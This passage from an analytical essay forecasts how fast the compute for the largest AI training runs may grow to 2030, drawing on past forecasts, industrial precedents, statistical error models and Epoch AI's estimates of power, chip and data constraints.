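Ryan Carey published the earlier one, *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), through AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run at the time, at about $10 million, and assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or 5x to 8x a year. Carey considered two limits:

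- A technology company might spend its whole research budget, about $20 billion, on one run. The trend would reach this in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend 1% of GDP, then about $200 billion, which would take 5 to 6 years.

Better specialised chips could add a few more years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years without drastic changes to the economy.

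*AI and Compute* (2022), written by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the same trend, assuming in its central case that computing per dollar would double every four years. In 2024 the largest run would cost more than the Apollo programme, and by 2026 it would cost as much as US GDP. Lohn and Musser also pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of making very many processors work together, and thought growth would almost certainly slow.

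Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs did slow, but not because anyone ran out of money. It had already slowed around 2018, when the largest runs cost millions of dollars, and even the $1.4 billion estimated for GPT-6 Astra is less than a tenth of Carey's spending limit for a private company. The cost of the largest run has grown only 1.7x a year since AlphaGo Zero, which cost $10 million. If compute had kept doubling at the rate OpenAI reported, starting from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in October 2026 would use about 6e32 FLOP, some 600,000 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute.

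Lohn and Musser's projection for 2026 was about 20,000 times too high, mostly because of the growth rate. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-3 in 2020, it would have reached about 2e30 FLOP by October 2026, 2,000 times the actual amount. The rest of the error comes from cheaper computing and different ways of pricing a run. They were right that the old rate could not last, but compute still grew substantially, and GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3.

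Growth could continue at the slower rate because budgets rose. The largest budget for a single run has risen several hundredfold since GPT-3, which cost a few million dollars to train. Companies also have more money to spend. Carey based the private limit on research spending of about $20 billion a year at Amazon and Google, and Amazon now plans capital expenditure of about $220 billion for 2026.

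Estimates of when spending growth must end are more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the spending limit. With costs growing 8x a year, a limit ten times higher postpones the end by only 1.1 years. A rise from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.8 years at 8x a year, 7.9 years at 3.5x and 11.3 years at 2.4x. The exhaustion calculation for Anthropic is also sensitive to the growth rate, and it extends a rate that the company has sustained for only about three years.

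If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5x a year from $1.4 billion, it will pass Carey's limits of $20 billion in late 2028 and $200 billion in late 2030. At the older estimate of 2.4x a year, it would pass them in late 2029 and the middle of 2032.

### Could AI earn enough to justify far more?

Past shares of GDP are only a rough guide to what investors will pay, since a technology that earns enough can attract more money than railways did. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. You and Bye think that no company of their size has grown faster. (The total is a little uncertain because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through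 cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut.)

A company's compute spending can keep growing without outpacing its revenue if revenue grows just as fast, but that would take enormous revenue. Frontier AI revenue growing 3x a year would reach the size of the present world economy in about six years, according to calculations by You and Bye. They argue from this that either growth slows within six years or AI will have transformed the economy, but they do not offer the calculation as a forecast.

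The second possibility is the main reply to cost-based forecasts. Workers earn roughly half of the world's income, about $60 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of their work at half the price, its sellers would earn $3 trillion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's projected compute bill for late 2029. AI might also create work that nobody does now. A company that expected such income could sensibly spend several percent of GDP on compute, and lenders who expected the same would supply the money.

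Recent revenue only partly supports this view. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth was slower than before. You and Bye put the company's revenue at $65 billion a year by the end of July, not far below the annual rate of $68 billion implied by revenue for the whole quarter. They suggest that the surge in early 2026 may have come from programming agents becoming skilled enough to be useful, as an earlier surge followed ChatGPT. If so, the next surge would depend on AI learning to do other kinds of work.

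AI developers can also do valuable work without being paid its full value. Rubio-Licht describes leading developers matching or undercutting one another's prices, while some customers move to cheaper open models. Such competition leaves much of the benefit with customers, as it did with mobile data. Anthropic warns investors that most of its revenue depends on usage, much of it without long-term contracts, whereas its computing commitments run for years.

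Higher revenue would not buy a proportionate amount of compute either. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% during the year, so part of the extra spending went to higher prices caused by scarcity. Investors would also have to commit money before the revenue arrived. For Anthropic to have $2.6 trillion worth of computing a year in late 2029, builders would need to start on most of the data centres by 2028. Even if Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would be only about $600 billion at that point.

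## What precedents can show about how long growth lasts

Past booms are a weak guide to when the growth of AI compute will end. Each stopped at its own limit, such as the number of people who wanted a phone, and how fast or how long it grew doesn't show how far AI is from its limits. Precedents are more useful for judging individual inputs to AI, above all money. Based on these precedents and direct estimates of the other inputs, a reasonable central guess is that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow about 3x a year to 2030. That is slower than the 5x a year since 2020, but it would still be a hundredfold rise.

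### Two opposed arguments

The case for a slowdown runs as follows:

1. AI's inputs are growing faster than almost anything has grown before.
2. Growth that fast has always ended within a few years.
3. AI is similar enough to the earlier cases to end as they did.
4. So the growth of AI compute will soon slow.

The case for persistence starts from AI's own record:

1. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010.
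2. A trend that has lasted so long usually continues, unless something obvious stands in its way.
3. Nothing obvious will stop this one before 2030.
4. So it will probably continue until then.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues for expecting growth to continue. It uses extrapolation as its baseline and notes that someone in 2020 could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well by extending the trend. But extrapolating from the doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018 would have overestimated the largest run of October 2026 by a factor of about 600,000.

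#### Is AI's growth really faster?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown exceptionally fast, but it is the product of several inputs that grow more slowly. The number of chips in those runs grew 1.7x a year, their power use about 2x and their cost 3.5x. Of these, only cost grew unusually fast compared with precedents of similar size. Across the whole AI industry, computing capacity has grown no faster than transistor output did in the late 1960s.

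#### The choice of reference class

AI belongs to several reference classes at once, and they give different answers.

| Reference class | Examples | How long fast growth lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime production | US fighters, tanks | About 3 years above 2x |
| Private investment booms | British railways, US telecoms | 3 to 4 years to the peak |
| State projects | Manhattan Project, Apollo | 2 to 4 years to the peak |
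| Computing and data | Transistors, flash memory, bitcoin mining, genome sequencing | 5 to 10 years at about 3x or more |
| AI's largest training runs | | 16 years at 4x to 5x, so far |

A forecaster who thinks of AI as a construction boom will expect it to peak soon, while one who thinks of it as a computing technology will expect several more years. Both descriptions are accurate. Nor does AI's own record settle the matter, because its length depends on what one counts. Suppose that the present falls at a random point in a trend's life. A trend that is already T years old then lasts at least t more years with probability

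T / (T + t)

Training compute has grown fast for 16 years, which gives an 80% chance of four more. Counting only from 2020, when language models became the largest models trained, gives 60%. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year for three years, which gives 43%. The lower figures are more relevant to the rest of this decade, because for most of the 2010s the largest runs cost so little that a company could multiply their size without building anything.

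#### How the cases were chosen

Writers pick precedents famous for growing fast, and often measure them over their fastest years. Growth nearly always slows after a period chosen this way, whatever the cause. The premise that fast growth always ends is therefore true partly because of how the precedents and periods were chosen.

Selection bias also makes rapid growth seem more likely to last than it is. Forecasters study AI compute because it has grown so much, and few people publish long-run trends for the many technologies whose early growth soon stopped. The overall growth rate of 4x to 5x a year since 2010 also hides a slowdown around 2018.

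#### Speed, total growth and distance to the limit

The record does not show that booms end after a certain total increase, any more than after a certain number of years. American fighter output peaked after rising 23-fold from 1940. Flash memory output rose about 350,000-fold in 17 years, and bitcoin's hash rate rose about 150-trillion-fold before it stalled. These totals mostly reflect how small each industry was when the records began.

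What matters is the distance to a limit. If a quantity x grows by a factor g each year and its limit is C, it arrives after

ln(C/x) / ln g

years. A limit 1,000 times higher than today's level is 4.3 years away at 5x a year and 10 years away at 2x. Fast growth does therefore tend to be short, but only if the limit is equally distant in each case.

#### How many independent cases there are

Many of the precedents are also related, so a dozen examples may provide only four or five independent tests. Transistors, DRAM, flash memory, supercomputers, mobile data and bitcoin mining all depended on the same long improvement in chipmaking. The American wartime cases drew on the same workers and materials, and ended with the same war. Similarly, AI's 16 years of growth were driven by the same few causes, so they shouldn't be counted as 16 separate successes for extrapolation.

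### What large samples show

Looking at a large collection of industries avoids some of the problems of relying on famous cases. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. In almost every case cumulative production grew roughly exponentially, although the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. Annual production seldom fell by much. The costs of information technologies fell along the same kind of curve as the costs of beer or gas pipelines, but faster. On this evidence, steady exponential growth is the normal pattern in industry and can last for decades.

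But most of that growth was slow. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses mostly the same database and lists logarithmic rates of production growth for 51 products, from 0.008 a year for milk to 0.708 for laser diodes. The table converts some of these to growth factors and adds AI.

| Quantity | Growth factor (per year) |
|---|---|
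| Milk | 1.01x |
| Median of the 51 products | About 1.12x |
| AI: number of chips sold, 2024 to 2025 | 1.2x |
| Solar panels | 1.4x |
| AI: number of chips in the largest training runs | 1.7x |
| Hard disk drives, transistors | 1.8x |
| DRAM | 1.9x |
| Laser diodes | 2.0x |
| AI: computing power of chips sold | 2.5x |
| AI: compute of the largest training runs | 5x |

Growth of 5x a year is far outside the sample, at more than twice the logarithmic rate of laser diodes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the AI figure covers six years of single projects, while the others are industry averages over up to 78 years. Growth in single years was sometimes much more extreme than these averages. The standard deviation of laser diodes' yearly logarithmic growth was 0.823, so one year of 5x growth would have been only 1.1 standard deviations above their average. Averaging 5x a year over six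 years would have been 2.7 standard deviations above it.

Neither sample is representative. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten unbroken years, which excludes any product that boomed and collapsed within a decade, as American tanks did in the 1940s. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from published studies of falling costs, and chemicals make up a large part of them. They also dropped DNA sequencing, perhaps the closest match to AI, because it had no production figures. The samples support the idea that industrial growth persists, but they include no product that grew 5x a year for long enough to show what happens next.

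### How far a trend forecast can miss

Even if a trend continues, random variation makes forecasts from it uncertain. Suppose that the logarithm of a quantity rises each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, a process that statisticians call a random walk with drift. A forecaster estimates the constant from m past yearly changes and predicts the level τ years ahead. The expected squared error of the forecast is then

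K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from new shocks, which add up over τ years. The second comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which has a variance of K²/m. That error repeats every year, so it grows to τ times its size and τ² times its variance. Lafond and colleagues use the formula for costs, but it applies to any quantity that behaves in this way.

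As an illustration, take a five-year forecast for the largest training runs, based on six years of growth at 5x. K is set at 0.3, close to the figure for hard disk production and to what Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year would imply. The expected squared error is

0.3² × (5 + 25/6) = 0.83

and its square root is 0.91. The central forecast is a 3,100-fold rise. A 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.91 = 1.5 either way on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 4.5, so it runs from 700-fold to 14,000-fold. That corresponds to growth of 3.7x to 6.7x a year. Lafond and colleagues found that one year's shock to costs tends to carry over into the next. Their average correction would widen the factor to about 5.4. If AI were as volatile as laser diode production, the factor would be about 60.

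These intervals are valid only if the underlying growth rate stays the same, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI's 2018 estimate was based on about five years of data. With K at 0.3, a nine-year forecast from it should have had a standard error of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, but the actual error was 13.3, almost nine times as large. Chance cannot explain an error of that size. The growth rate had changed, and the formula does not allow for such changes.

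### Why early data cannot reveal an S-curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic function,

x(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where C is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the time at which x reaches half the ceiling. Its logarithmic growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/C). While x is a tiny fraction of C, this is almost exactly r, as in an exponential. The table applies the formula to a quantity that starts out growing 5x a year.

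| Share of the ceiling reached | Current growth factor (per year) | Years until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9x | 2.9 |
| 5% | 4.6x | 1.8 |
| 10% | 4.3x | 1.4 |
| 25% | 3.3x | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.2x | 0 |

If the ceiling for a training run were 1e29 FLOP, a model of 1e27 FLOP would be at 1% of it and growth would still be 4.9x a year. If the ceiling were 1e31, growth would be 5.0x. Although the two ceilings differ a hundredfold, no one can measure AI compute precisely enough to tell these growth rates apart. Growth would not fall below Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x until the largest run reached 14% of the ceiling, only about a year before it reached half. Estimates of new models' compute often take months to appear, so much of the slowdown could be over before anyone confirmed it.

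It is just as easy to mistake a temporary slowdown for the end of growth. Growth in mobile data fell to 1.5x in 2016, which looked like the top of an S-curve, but recovered to almost 1.8x by 2018. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that forecast technologies by extending trends and found that growth curves such as the logistic are still popular. They note that success depends on fitting a suitable curve, and early data cannot show which curve is suitable. For mobile phones, the clue to the ceiling was the world's population rather than anything in the sales figures.

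### Estimating each constraint directly

The alternative is to ask how much of each input AI developers could obtain. In 2024, Epoch AI did this for four possible bottlenecks and estimated the largest training run each would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Estimated supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
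| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in computation | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power was the likeliest limit behind Epoch's overall estimate of 2e29 FLOP, and chips came next.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 GW.

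To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch projected that American data centres would have 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. It assumed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which would give that run 8 GW.

The study projected that the number of chips produced would grow 1.3x to 2x a year. Factories for silicon wafers seemed adequate, but high-bandwidth memory and packaging were scarce. Its central estimate was that a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

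The data estimate is the least certain. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data allows a model 30 times larger and 900 times the compute, or about 8e28 FLOP. Images, video and audio could raise that severalfold. The study left out synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves.

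The last constraint is the time signals take to pass through a model and between its chips. Training proceeds in batches, and each batch must finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets a developer process larger batches, but beyond a certain point, larger batches hardly speed up learning. Larger models have more layers to pass through and need more batches, so a large enough model cannot finish training in a reasonable time, however many chips the developer uses.

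#### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The power estimates now look cautious. Colossus 2 had reached about 0.95 GW by September 2026, and if the power of the largest site kept growing at the recent rate of 2.3x a year, it would pass 5 GW in late 2028. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and that the company expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. That would be more than the 8 GW the study expected one company to devote to a single training run in 2030.

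If the number of chips produced grows 1.3x to 2x a year and new chips get about 1.44x faster each year, the total computing power produced should grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. It has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, close to the middle of that range.

A shortage of training data seems less of a problem than it did in 2024. Epoch AI warned in a 2025 report that the largest training runs could use up public human-written text before 2027, but reasoning models have since made synthetic data more useful. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek is estimated to have generated trillions of tokens for the reasoning training of its R1 model from tens of millions of human-made ones.

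The weakest assumption is the share of the world's hardware that one training run will use. The 2024 study assumed 16% to 40%. GPT-6 Astra's training needed the equivalent of only about 2% of the chips operating at the end of 2025, and the 2025 report gives 2.5% for frontier runs in general. Developers could use far more for a single run, but they have chosen to use most of their computing for experiments and customers. A study of supply cannot show whether they will continue to do so.

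It is also uncertain whether training runs will keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It projected that runs would reach about nine months around 2027, which was its estimate of the longest worthwhile run. The 2025 report cites signs that runs have instead settled at about two months. On the same chips, a two-month run uses less than a quarter of the compute of a nine-month run.

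That report still projected that training compute would grow 4x to 5x a year and reach 1e29 FLOP by 2030, about 1,000 times the largest models of 2025. It also projected that installed computing capacity would grow 2.3x a year, but capacity tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, considers several reasons growth might slow sooner and finds most unconvincing. It acknowledges that investors might stop paying, but reports little sign of this in 2025.

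### Signs of slowing and persistence in 2026

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in September 2025 that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will wait to see returns from one project before paying for the next.

| Spending on compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
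| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $300 billion | Have new chip factories built | 4 to 5 years |

The article estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. At 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. If it took 2.4 years instead, growth would fall to 2.6x a year. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2x a year, and the article estimated that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster for the company from around 2030 to around 2035. Training compute could still grow 5x a year for another year or two, according to the article, if developers used more of their hardware for training.

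Its prediction for company spending has not come true so far. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing even faster. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, in line with the shorter lead times in the table. Revenue has also grown faster than the 3x a year given in the 2025 report as necessary to justify continued investment.

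The largest projects show more signs of slowing. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is well below what growth of 5x a year from GPT-3 would have produced. Epoch AI expected the record for the largest data centre to pause at Colossus 2, and thought that even after the pause it was unlikely to grow faster through 2028 than its past rate of 3.3x a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, compares the 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. It calculates that the raw speed of the largest training systems grew 3.55x a year. At that rate, training compute can grow 5x a year only if training runs get longer or make better use of the chips.

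Growth in chip sales is harder to interpret. Epoch AI sees a possible further slowdown, which may only be the usual lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

### Stops that industrial history hardly contains

Some possible causes of a stop in growth have few precedents. In late 2026, AI companies proposed limits on AI. Industries have often restricted output, but usually to protect profits, as the three companies that dominate DRAM did when they held back expansion. Governments have also banned fast-growing industries, as China did with bitcoin mining in 2021, but miners elsewhere replaced the lost capacity. A safety agreement among the leading AI developers would be different because it would bind the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A cap on the size of training runs would stop their growth directly, but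 a cap on what models can do might let companies keep buying chips to serve customers.

In all the wartime precedents, fighting raised demand for a product, but a war that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan would cut the supply of advanced chips almost at once. Finally, AI might take over much of AI research. That could make compute so valuable that investment accelerates, or produce methods that need less of it. Epoch AI lists research automation, along with regulation, investor sentiment and supply bottlenecks, among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. A forecaster can't get the probability of such events from other industries' growth rates and has to estimate it separately.

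### Combining precedents with constraints

A forecast can use precedents to help estimate spending and the constraints to estimate what that spending can buy. The size of the largest run depends on the number of AI chips in the world, the share that the run uses and how long it lasts. The table below shows the calculation for a 100-day run in 2030 at 40% utilisation, the same assumptions as in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

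The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, it will buy another 33 million. The table shows four paths for spending after that, all assuming that price-performance improves 1.49x a year and no chips wear out. The columns on the right give the compute of the largest run and, in brackets, its yearly growth from GPT-6 Astra's 1e27 FLOP.

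| Spending after 2026 | World stock at end of 2029 (H100-equivalents) | Run uses 2% | Run uses 10% | Run uses 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7x a year | 870 million | 6e28 (2.7x) | 3e29 (3.9x) | 8e29 (4.9x) |
| Follows analysts' forecasts | 390 million | 3e28 (2.2x) | 1.4e29 (3.2x) | 4e29 (4.0x) |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 290 million | 2e28 (2.0x) | 1e29 (3.0x) | 3e29 (3.7x) |
| Halves in 2027 and stays there | 170 million | 1e28 (1.8x) | 6e28 (2.6x) | 1.5e29 (3.3x) |

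Precedents can help a forecaster assign probabilities to the rows. Growth of 1.7x a year would take the cloud companies' capital expenditure to about $3.7 trillion in 2029, or 10% of US GDP, well above the peak share of GDP invested in British railways. That is possible if AI transforms the economy, but no earlier boom came close, so a forecaster might give it a 10% chance. A fall by half, as happened in American telecoms after 2000, might get 20%. The analysts' path might get 40% and constant spending 30%.

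Which column applies depends on how many of their chips AI companies put into a single run. A run that uses 2% of the world's chips would continue present practice. To reach 10%, a developer with 30% of the world's chips would have to put a third of them into one run. The 26% column uses the central assumption of Epoch's 2024 study. Reasonable weights for the three columns might be 30%, 50% and 20%, in that order.

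If spending and share are independent, these weights give a median of about 1e29 FLOP, or growth of 3x a year. The chance of reaching 2e29 is about 21%, and the chance of growth near 5x a year is 2%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of a binding limit on training runs would lower the 21% to about 17%. Spending and share probably move together, since investors who cut spending would also hesitate to fund one enormous run, and that makes very high and very low outcomes more likely.

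The weights are only judgements, and someone who expects AI revenue to keep tripling would put more on the top row. Longer runs or a general switch to 8-bit arithmetic could also make every figure two or three times bigger. Better evidence would help most on how developers divide their chips between one large training run and everything else, which matters more to the forecast than whether the investment boom lasts. Going from a 2% share to 26% makes the largest run 13 times bigger, compared with five times for going from the bottom row to the top.
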